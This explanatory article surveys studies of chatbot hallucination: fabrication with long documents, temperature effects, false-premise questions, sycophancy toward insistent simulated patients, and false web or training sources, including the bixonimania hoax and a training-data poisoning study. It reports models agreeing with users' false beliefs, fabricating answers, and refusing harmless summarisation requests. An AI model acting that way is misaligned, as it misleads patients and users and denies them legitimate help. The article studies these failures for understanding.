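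Roig gave all 35 models documents totaling about 32,000 tokens, or roughly 60 pages. Twenty-six also received 128,000 tokens, and 11 received 200,000, or about 400 pages. The table shows selected results, each at the temperature and on the hardware that gave the best score. "Facts found" is the share of correct answers to questions about a single document.

| Model | Facts found, 32,000 tokens | Fabrication, 32,000 tokens | Fabrication, 128,000 tokens | Fabrication, 200,000 tokens |
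| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% | 12.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate, 1.19 percent with the shortest documents. The median model fabricated answers to about 25 percent of the questions about missing facts, and only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10 percent. These figures are favorable because they use each model's best temperature, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

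All 11 models tested with 200,000 tokens fabricated more than 10 percent of the time. That result is a little misleading, because the test did not include three models that had done better than Qwen3 Next at 128,000 tokens. But the effect of length is clear, since all 11 fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, with increases ranging from less than one percentage point to more than 62.

The pattern was less uniform at 128,000 tokens, where fabrication rose for 19 of the 26 models and fell for seven. Some of those seven were weak models that also became much worse at finding facts, so their lower fabrication rates don't mean they handled long documents well.

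### Finding facts and inventing them

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding facts, but Llama fabricated almost 15 times as often. The two models would have scored about the same on a test that covered only facts present in the documents.

A model can be good at finding and repeating an answer that is in a document, yet still give a wrong one when the answer is missing. In that case it has to respond that the documents don't contain the answer, even though the question calls for a name or a number and the documents are full of them.

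Roig found that a model's family predicted its fabrication rate better than its size did. With the shortest documents, Llama 3.1 405B fabricated 26.5 percent of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3 Next did so 7 percent of the time. Roig suggests that some developers train their models specifically to resist fabrication. That would fit the argument that models guess because their training gives them too little reason to decline to answer, but the study didn't examine how developers had trained the models.

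### Did temperature zero increase fabrication?

Roig argues that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. As evidence, Roig counts how often each temperature gave the best result across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware.

| Measure | Zero was best | One of the three higher temperatures was best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
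| Finding facts in one document | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Combining facts from several documents | 51 (57%) | 39 (43%) |
| Lowest fabrication | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |

A temperature of zero had the lowest fabrication rate in 42 of the 90 combinations. The other three temperatures had the lowest rate in the remaining 48, an average of 16 each. If the four settings differed only by luck, each would have the lowest rate in about 22 or 23 combinations.

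This doesn't prove that setting the temperature to zero reduces fabrication. The 25 percent figure assumes that each of the four temperatures is equally likely to come out best by chance. But if fabrication rose steadily with temperature in half the combinations and fell steadily in the other half, the best setting would always be 0 or 1, and zero would be best about 50 percent of the time. The 47 percent result could therefore occur even if fabrication had no overall tendency to rise or fall with temperature. The 90 combinations are also not independent, because many involve the same model with a different document length or different hardware.

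The count therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that no single temperature gives the least fabrication for every model. In about half the combinations, some higher temperature did better than zero. To show that zero usually makes fabrication worse, Roig would have to find that one particular alternative, such as 0.7, did better than zero in most combinations.

The differences were also small. With the shortest documents, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points. (Roig later describes this gap as the advantage of temperature zero, but the best temperature was not always zero.) A few models were more sensitive to temperature, including Llama 3.1 405B, which had a gap of 7.9 points. With the longest documents, most gaps were below 2 points. The choice of model mattered far more than temperature, since the best and worst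 models differed by more than 70 points.

Roig's figures also suggest that a developer could gain little by tuning the temperature to reduce fabrication. With the shortest documents, 28 of the 35 models fabricated less than one percentage point more often at their most accurate temperature than at the temperature where they fabricated least. The largest difference was 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B.

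Differences this small are hard to separate from noise. At temperature zero, Qwen3 235B fabricated 24.01 percent of the time on one server and 21.63 percent on another with the same kind of chips. DeepSeek V3.1 varied even more between two kinds of hardware, from 6.35 to 14.38 percent. That gap is much larger than most effects of temperature, and Roig suspects that different versions of the software that ran the model caused it.

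### Endless repetition

The study's stronger evidence against temperature zero concerns answers that never finish. A model sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase, and each repetition can make another more likely. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it can't leave the loop as long as that token continues the repetition. If the program instead draws at random and has a 5 percent chance of leaving the loop at each repetition, it has about a 92 percent chance of getting out within 50 repetitions.

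Roig counted an answer as a loop if it was cut off at the maximum length. The table shows some of the models with the clearest effects.

| Model and document length | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.4 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B, 200,000 tokens | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
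| Llama 3.2 3B, 32,000 tokens | 3.23% | 1.65% | 1.18% | 0.20% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

This pattern is much more consistent than the one for fabrication. Of the ten models with significant effects, eight had fewer loops with each increase in temperature, and the other two had fewer at 1 than at 0. Roig emphasizes that GLM 4.7 had 48 times as many loops at 0 as at 1. The ratio is so large mainly because loops were extremely rare at 1. The difference was about 2.5 percentage points.

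For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 12 points. But with the shortest documents, most models had few or no loops at any temperature. Google's warning about looping at low temperatures suggests that the problem isn't limited to the open models in this study.

A loop, like gibberish, is unlikely to fool anyone. Raising the temperature to avoid loops may make more answers usable without reducing the number of false ones.

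### How far these results apply

Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an AI vendor, and created the test method. No one has repeated the findings with a different method. The documents were all in English and came from templates, so real contracts or reports might give different results. Roig ran the experiments around the end of 2025, and developers have released stronger open models since then.

The study also left out closed models, such as Claude and the main GPT and Gemini models. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) offers a little evidence about them from 20 questions, each asked five times per model at each temperature. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 85 percent of the time at both 0 and 0.7, and Gemini 3 Pro was right 75 percent of the time at both. GPT-5 went from 85 to 87 percent, but its temperature may not have changed, since GPT-5 normally accepts only the default.

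With 100 answers per setting, a 2-point difference is just two answers. The test also measured overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether temperature affects how often these models invent facts that are missing from a document.

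## What happens when the question contains a falsehood?

A false premise is a false assumption built into a question. Roig's questions about missing facts each had one, because they assumed the documents contained an answer. People also ask such questions by accident, when they misremember a name or repeat a rumor. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) found false premises in about 13 percent of 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

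A good reply to a question with a false premise points out the mistake, but models often answer as if the premise were true. A user who already believed it has little reason to doubt the answer.

### Why models accept false premises

In the text that models learn from, a question about when a battle took place is nearly always followed by a date, because people seldom ask about battles that never happened. Pre-training therefore makes a date a likely continuation even if the battle is invented. The question also supplies much of the wording for a false answer, just as the job advertisements in Indukuri and Agrawal's experiment supplied skills for a model to add to a résumé.

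Post-training teaches chatbots to decline some of these questions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this works inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The researchers studied features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts. They found "can't answer" features that are active by default and lead the model to reply that it lacks the information, unless features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model activated its features for a known name and answered "basketball". When asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown person, it declined.

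The researchers then activated the features for a known answer while asking about Batkin, and the model answered that Batkin plays chess, which is good evidence that these features help to control whether the model answers. A model can also make up an answer without this intervention when it recognizes a name but has little other information about the person. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper by other people. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

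A model can also accept a premise that conflicts with what it learned in training. This can result from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy. Post-training can encourage this tendency. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that preference models, which stand in for human raters during training, reward sycophantic answers.

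Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* reports a test of five models, all now old. The researchers first confirmed that the models could match the brand names of drugs to their generic names. They then gave each model 50 requests that made no sense because the two names meant the same drug. In one, they claimed that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead, although Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen. The three GPT models complied every time, and even a Llama model designed to withhold medical advice complied 42 percent of the time. Ignorance can't explain these failures, because the models had already matched the names correctly.

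### Questions about things that don't exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested models on 62,411 invented terms and names, made by recombining pieces of real ones. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and other combinations produced the "Battle for Wagner" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". The terms come from medicine, science and law, and most of the names are of events.

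Some combinations might be real, so the researchers searched for each one in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, using four capitalization patterns, and discarded any that appeared even once. Dolma is incomplete and ends in 2023, so they ran two further checks on part of the set. A web search flagged 4.6 percent of the combinations as real, and 6.9 percent had close variants in use. Leaving these out did not change the findings.

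Any answer that treats an invented thing as real is a hallucination, so the researchers needed no list of correct answers. They had another language model judge whether each reply abstained. The study's six core models, all small and open, answered questions about every invented thing. They treated the inventions as real in 16.2 percent of answers when asked directly whether the thing existed, and in 33.4 percent when asked what it meant. Overall hallucination rates ranged from 7.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 percent for Gemma 3 12B.

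The researchers tested 23 models in all, most of them on smaller samples. This table shows how often some of the models treated invented terms as real, depending on the question.

| Model | Whether it exists | What it means | When it began | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
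| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

When asked whether a term existed, most of these models usually denied it, but they explained the term far more often when the question assumed it existed. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the test, accepted 6.3 percent of the terms when asked whether they existed, but explained 41.6 percent when the question assumed they did.

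The figures for meaning probably overstate the problem a little. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model could infer a sensible definition from the two words. That definition counts as a hallucination unless the model makes clear that it is guessing. A model can't infer a date or place of discovery this way, so those columns are better evidence of fabrication.

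Newer and larger models were not always better. Gemini 2.5 Flash explained 33.2 percent of the invented terms, fewer than the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash did. But when asked for the date of an invented event or other named thing, it gave one 37.8 percent of the time, compared with 14.3 percent for the newer model. Llama 3.3 70B explained 50.9 percent of the terms, almost twice the rate of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

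Specialized training had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, which Google trained for medicine, accepted invented medical terms 47.2 percent of the time, compared with 90.1 percent for the general model Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral, another medical model, did worse than the general model it came from (76.0 percent against 66.8), and so did SaulLM, a legal model (89.7 against 63.8).

Jung and Gonen also report higher rates for reasoning models than for others. They were comparing different models, however, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. When they raised the amount of reasoning in GPT-OSS 20B from low to medium, it accepted fewer inventions. (These figures leave out answers that the model never finished, which became more common with more reasoning.)

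A model can score well on this test by declining to answer too often, so the researchers also asked about common, real things. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which abstained most on invented things, also tended to abstain more on real ones. Llama's rate of 7.3 percent partly reflects this general tendency.

Some replies that correctly denied a thing existed still made other false claims. In a sample of 64 abstentions, 17.2 percent did. When the researchers asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event was widely known, but then described a derailment near Atlanta's airport that it said had grounded a plane in 2017. The researchers marked that as a hallucination too.

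The results for invented subjects such as entermolecule chemistry probably indicate how models handle obscure real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and data, how often models declined to answer questions about invented things correlated strongly with how often they declined for rare real things (0.78), but only weakly with how often they declined for common ones (0.31).

### Phones, orthodontics and computer code

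Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the Apple model that developers can use in their apps. It runs on the user's device and has about 3 billion weights. When they asked it 110 questions with false premises, it answered 69.1 percent of them confidently. Three other models of similar size, Gemma, Llama and Ministral, confidently answered 26.4, 12.7 and 7.3 percent. Raising the temperature of these three from zero to 0.7 changed their rates by at most 3.5 percentage points.

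The Apple model did refuse other kinds of requests. It refused to summarize 18.4 percent of a set of harmless texts, while the other three models refused none. Its stated confidence didn't help identify errors, because it averaged about 99 out of 100 whether the model was right or wrong. The researchers also trained a program to separate the model's confident right answers from its confident wrong ones using features visible to users, such as length and cautious wording. The program scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

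Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics at a temperature of zero. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented, such as a bracket brand or a skull measurement. Errors that could change a patient's treatment appeared in 26.7 percent of the responses to those questions, compared with 1.8 percent for the other 55. Part of this gap comes from the scoring rules. Most of the serious errors were invented treatment protocols, which could be counted only if the question itself contained an invention.

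The prominence of the invention made little difference to the rate of serious errors, which was 29.0 percent when the question was about the invented thing and 24.8 percent when the invented thing was one detail in an otherwise realistic question. Of the 225 responses to questions with an invention, 175 contained none of the 36 expressions of doubt that the researchers' software looked for.

Programmers face a similar problem when they ask for code that uses a nonexistent software package. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that no one could fulfill. Some named an invented package, while others asked for something mathematically impossible or contained contradictory requirements. The models wrote code with no basis in reality 54 percent of the time and refused 31 percent of the time. In most of the remaining cases they found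 a legitimate way around the problem, such as correcting a misspelled name. They wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses to similar requests that were possible.

One request was about "dotenv-vault-lite", an invented package for the programming language JavaScript. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, explained how to install it, listed its options and added a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models made up something in response. Such answers can be dangerous because an attacker can publish harmful code under the invented name and wait for people to install it.

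The models handled obvious mistakes much better than plausible ones. They were fooled by 14 percent of the requests with a misspelled package name, but by 94 percent of those with a correctly spelled but invented JavaScript package. Familiar parts of a name, such as "dotenv" (a real package), may suppress the tendency to decline, but Dasu and colleagues did not examine the models' internal workings to test this.

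Larger models did better mainly on requests that were impossible in theory. The error rate on those fell from 84 percent for the smallest models (up to 7 billion weights) to 32 percent for the largest (80 billion or more). For invented packages and features, it fell only from 88 to 61 percent. A larger model may be better at working out that a task is impossible, but it can't work out by reasoning whether someone has published a package with a particular name.

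The wording of a request also mattered. Models produced baseless code for 64 percent of the requests presented as examples for a company's internal documents, compared with 44 percent of those that began "Quick question". Models seem to check a request less carefully when it sounds like approved, routine work.

### How strongly the user believes it

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into queries at five levels of insistence. The first level asked neutrally whether the claim was true, the second expressed a tentative belief in it, and the third took it for granted. The fourth asked for an article supporting the claim, and the fifth also demanded evidence and citations.

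Models agreed with false claims more often as the wording became more insistent. Models with reasoning turned on failed to challenge between 26 and 42 percent of false claims when averaged over all five levels of insistence, and between 37 and 70 percent at the most insistent level.

The researchers also ran the same models with reasoning off or reduced, which tests the effect of reasoning more fairly than comparing different models. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy on false claims rose from 68.6 to 73.7 percent. For Qwen 3 8B, it rose from 54.7 to 67.2 percent, but accuracy on true claims fell from 76.8 to 69.8 percent. Part of Qwen's gain therefore came from disagreeing more often overall.

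Reasoning also made the models less likely to give a neutral answer, so their mistakes were more decisive. The researchers read 240 cases in which two reasoning models had supported a false claim. In 57 percent, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning but supported the claim anyway. In 43 percent, it presented the evidence selectively or misrepresented facts. About 12 percent involved fabricated evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for an article. Asking for an article in favor of a claim is slightly different from asking a question about it, since a writer can argue one side without endorsing it.

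### Patients who are sure of the wrong diagnosis

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, tested whether a lower temperature keeps a model from being misled by a user's mistaken belief. They used 1,273 multiple-choice cases in the style of the American medical licensing exam, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini played the patient. In standard consultations, the patient described the case fully and neutrally. In biased ones, the patient believed one of the wrong answers throughout, emphasized whatever seemed to support it, and mentioned but played down the evidence against it.

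Six models each played the doctor. They did not see the exam text, so they had to learn about the case by talking with the patient for three rounds. Each model then chose one of the four answers. The table shows average accuracy over three runs at a temperature of 1. The last two columns show two attempts to recover the accuracy lost in biased consultations.

| Model | Standard patient | Biased patient | Biased patient, broad prompt | Biased patient, o1-mini decides |
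| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 78.6% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 69.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 50.0% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 54.0% | 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 29.6% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 39.8% | 65.8% |

The biased patient lowered accuracy by between 7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 39 points (GPT-3.5). GPT-3.5 scored 25 percent, as expected from guessing, but it wasn't guessing, since it chose the patient's answer in 81 percent of its errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 46.7 percent of its errors. Zuo and colleagues compare these figures with the 33.3 percent expected from choosing among the three wrong answers at random. That baseline is probably too low, because they deliberately gave the patient the most plausible wrong answer, which models would tend to choose more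 often even without the patient's suggestion.

The researchers repeated the consultations at temperatures of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. With a standard patient, lowering the temperature helped the stronger models a little, adding 3.2 points for GPT-4o and 4.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a biased patient, lowering it did not consistently help the stronger models, and it made some weaker models worse. GPT-3.5 lost another 2.8 points and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B another 13.3.

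The temperature formula shows why a patient's insistence on a wrong diagnosis can change a chatbot's answer. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis a probability of 60 percent, the patient's preferred diagnosis 20 percent, and two others 10 percent each. Suppose the patient's insistence then adds 2 to the logit of the preferred diagnosis, which multiplies its weight by about 7.4. After rescaling, the preferred diagnosis has a probability of 65 percent and the right one 26 percent.

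At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the patient's wrong diagnosis rises to 85 percent, and that of the right one falls to 14 percent. At zero, the model always agrees with the patient, though it would always have given the right diagnosis if the patient hadn't insisted. If the right diagnosis remains more likely despite the patient's insistence, as it probably did in most of GPT-4o's cases, a low temperature still favors it.

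Zuo and colleagues also tried three added instructions. One, asking the model to look for bias in the patient's account, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 7.8 points but changed the other models' accuracy by no more than 2.5 points in either direction. Another, asking the model to separate objective facts from subjective statements before deciding, lowered accuracy for four of the six models, by as much as 7 points.

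The third instruction, the "broad prompt" in the table, told the model to consider all relevant medical aspects. It improved all six models' scores, by 2.5 to 5.5 points. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro regained about half of what they had lost, and the weaker models regained a much smaller share. The broad prompt was the most useful instruction and the only one that didn't mention bias. It may have helped most because it led the models to consider diagnoses other than the patient's.

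Giving the final decision to a second model worked much better. The original model still talked to the patient, but o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, then read the whole conversation and chose the answer. Accuracy with a biased patient rose by 9.7 to 38.7 points for five of the models and fell by 1 point for GPT-4o.

Much of this improvement came from o1-mini being better at the exam, since it also raised accuracy with standard patients by up to 17 points. With o1-mini deciding, a biased patient still reduced accuracy by 5.5 to 14.8 points compared with a standard one. When o1-mini held the whole conversation itself, accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, from 87.2 to 85.1 percent. This suggests that the first model's side of the conversation passed on some of the patient's bias. The study included no strong second model without reasoning, so it can't show how much the reasoning contributed.

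All the models in this experiment are old; the newest dates from November 2024. The simulated patients also used medical language and held to their beliefs more firmly than most real patients would. Zuo and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test and accept that it may overstate the effect in ordinary use.

### Do newer models resist better?

Manoranjan and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026, using 1,391 medical cases and nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which free users of Claude and ChatGPT get. Each model received each case in full at the start and listed five possible diagnoses in order. A simulated patient then pressed a belief over three turns without giving any new medical information.

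The researchers varied how wrong the belief was. When the patient suggested a wrong diagnosis close to the right one, the nine models moved it to the top of their lists in 32.1 percent of conversations on average. The rate was 10.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the patient claimed to have an invented disease, such as "Avernex syndrome", Claude never put it first, GPT-5.6 Luna put it first in 2.8 percent of conversations, and Gemma 3 27B, an older open model, put it first in half.

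These figures show clear progress in rejecting invented diseases, but a model can go wrong without adopting the patient's belief. When a patient held a closely related wrong belief, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its top diagnosis in 41.5 percent of conversations, usually to one that neither it nor the patient had put first. On the licensing exam cases, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12 points of accuracy under this pressure. GPT-4o lost less in the earlier experiment, but the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. In the newer test, the models had to name a diagnosis instead of picking from four options, and the researchers had turned reasoning off. The same models might do better with reasoning on, since o1-mini held up well.

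When a patient expressed only mild doubt and suggested no other diagnosis, the nine models changed their top diagnosis in 65 percent of conversations on average. The most persuasive patients claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had long dismissed, and the models accepted this claim 43 percent of the time.

Disagreement did not cause all of these changes. GPT-5.6 Luna dropped 19.5 percent of the diagnoses it had rated most confidently even when the patient only asked a neutral follow-up question. Most of the other models dropped 11.4 percent or less.

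### The cost of warning the model

One possible remedy is to tell the model to check every question for false assumptions. Wang and colleagues tested several versions of this on four sets of questions, with models from five families. Some versions added a warning to the prompt, while others had the model list the assumptions in a question and check each one before answering. In nearly every case, the methods that led models to catch more false assumptions also led them to challenge more true ones.

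The models performed worst at checking whether a question's assumptions were true. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 93.7 percent of the false assumptions but accepted only 76.3 percent of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96 percent of the false assumptions and accepted 31 percent of the true ones. The smaller models usually did worse on true assumptions because they tended to reject anything they couldn't confirm.

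Most real questions don't contain a false assumption, so a model that sometimes challenges true assumptions can be wrong in most of its objections. Suppose 13 of every 100 questions contain a false assumption, as in the WildChat sample, and each question has only one assumption to check. With the general-knowledge figures, the model would correctly challenge about 12 of the 13 false assumptions. It would also wrongly challenge about 21 of the 87 true ones, so nearly two-thirds of its objections would be mistaken.

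When Wang and colleagues weighted their results by the same 13 percent, asking the question without a warning scored best. Their score treats a wrongful correction as being as bad as a missed false premise, but in a question about a drug dose, missing the false premise could do far more harm. They also note that false premises may be more common in subjects such as medicine and law, which would make warnings more useful there.

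Warnings can work well when the model already knows the relevant facts. In the experiment with Tylenol, the researchers told the models that they could reject a request and asked them to recall the medical facts first. The GPT models then rejected 94 percent of the illogical requests and gave the right reason. The researchers also trained two models to reject such requests, and those models then rejected 99 to 100 percent of them. According to Mass General Brigham, the training did not make the models reject sensible requests, and they still did well on ten tests of general and medical knowledge.

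Training may also explain some of the recent progress. BullshitBench tests models with 100 nonsensical questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that, before the second half of 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time. Late that year, new Claude models began to challenge it more than 70 percent of the time. An Arena summary of the results for more than 80 models attributes the lead of Claude 4.5 and 4.6 to specific training choices rather than size or reasoning. One of the three AI judges was a Claude model, which could have favored Claude's answers, although the other two came from OpenAI and Google.

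## What happens when the sources a chatbot reads are false?

Chatbots can also pick up falsehoods from their training text and from the pages that software fetches while they answer. A falsehood in the training text affects the model's weights, so it can appear in any conversation until the developer retrains or replaces the model, and the answer doesn't show where it came from. A falsehood on a fetched page affects only the answers that draw on that page, but it can reach them much faster, because a chatbot can use a page as soon as a search engine lists it.

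### Faithful to a false page

If a fetched page is wrong, a model that follows it perfectly gives a false answer, as in the faithful summary of the mistaken TechCorp story. An outdated page can also mislead a model. The blog Status-Q (2025) describes a chatbot that was asked whether to worry about bird flu. It replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but its source was a BBC article from nearly 20 years earlier, which may well have been accurate when it was published. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reports that chatbots also frequently failed to distinguish satire from ordinary news, and opinion from fact. Their links often didn't match the sources they named, which makes such mistakes harder for users to catch. According to DW, one of the broadcasters that ran the study, 31 percent of the answers had serious sourcing problems.

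To judge a page, a model would need to know its date and publisher, roughly how reliable that publisher is, and whether other sources independently support its claims. Suppose two websites each get a certain kind of claim wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1 percent of such claims. If the second site copies everything from the first, both will be wrong on 10 percent, so the second site adds no evidence.

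One false story can appear on many sites, and chatbots that read those sites may repeat it as fact. TechBriefly (2025) describes an example from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. Someone imitated the Romanian news outlet Digi24 and used AI to create fake audio of Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, comparing Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six chatbots, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, repeated the story as fact. Several cited sites in the Pravda network, which has links to Russian disinformation.

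A model would also need a way to determine when to prefer a page to what it learned in training, since it will repeat hoaxes if it always follows fetched pages and miss recent events if it never does. Shortly after Pope Leo's election in 2025, several leading chatbots still answered that Francis was pope. Status-Q notes that Copilot did so in a reply that also mentioned Francis's death. The old answer probably came from training text, and the chatbots should have used a current news page instead. With the fake Digi24 report, however, the model should have rejected the page.

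### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to show students how information gets into language models. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that much of the models' training text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages. She wanted to put the made-up word on the web and see whether it appeared in chatbots' answers.

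In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review). They described bixonimania as a rare condition in which blue light, such as the light from screens, turns the eyelids pink. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial in which people exposed to blue light for four weeks developed more pigment around their eyes. The team planted many signs that the paper was a hoax:

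- The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and his university doesn't exist.
- The title describes the trial as having "an r-BS design".
- The methods section describes the participants as "fifty made-up individuals".
- The participants have Fitzpatrick skin types such as Q and Z, although the real Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI.
- The "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometers, which is mostly green to red.
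- The funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, "for its work in advanced trickery".

Some features made the paper look more credible. Three of its nine references have "bixonimania" in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team introduced the disease. The abstract contains few of the jokes and does not disclose that the participants are made up. A chatbot whose search software supplied only the abstract would have had much less evidence that the paper was fake than one given the whole paper.

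Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports several chatbot answers from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called the invented disease, bixonimania, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the disease. Futurism adds that Perplexity's search engine also treated it as real. Some of the questions named bixonimania, but others asked about discolored eyelids and blue light.

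When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the chatbots first proposed conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen. A user who asks one quick question may therefore be less likely to hear about it than someone who keeps asking because no ordinary diagnosis seems to fit.

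The dates suggest that the earliest answers came from fetched pages, although the experiment is often taken as a lesson about training data. The first blog post appeared in March 2024. For training data to explain those answers, a developer would have had to collect the post, train a model on it and release that model within about a month. Search software could have found the post within days. By 2026 the false text had been online for two years, so answers could have come from either source.

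The hoax also reached the medical literature. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, November 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes and found that those with more severe darkening spent more time looking at screens. Its discussion section presented bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light, and cited a source for it. Neither the reviewers nor the editors at *Cureus*, the peer-reviewed journal that published the paper, had caught the mistake.

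Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, since a peer-reviewed article looks like independent support, but she does not compare chatbots' answers from before and after the article appeared. A chatbot's own errors can start a similar loop. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues warn in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) that references invented by a model can spread misinformation through medical records and teaching materials, which other people and models may then use.

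*Cureus* retracted the article on March 30, 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and notes that the paper's authors disagreed. *Nature* reported the hoax in early April. On April 10, the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, almost two years after posting it. The replacement page, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason.

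Chatbots were still inconsistent shortly before the story came out. According to Futurism, ChatGPT answered in March 2026 that bixonimania was probably a made-up or fringe label, but a few days later answered that the disease was real. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. After the news coverage, several chatbots began to answer correctly, but they may not have become better at judging sources. A search for bixonimania now finds articles explaining that it is fake, and a model could give the right answer by repeating them.

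The experiment shows that a few pages can be enough to get an invented disease into chatbots' answers. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the published accounts give example answers but no rates.

### False text in the training data

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 tested what happens when a language model's training data contains false information. According to NYU Langone, the medical center where Eric Oermann led the research, the team simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by adding false medical articles written by AI. Replacing as little as 0.001 percent of the training data with misinformation significantly increased the risk of harmful medical answers.

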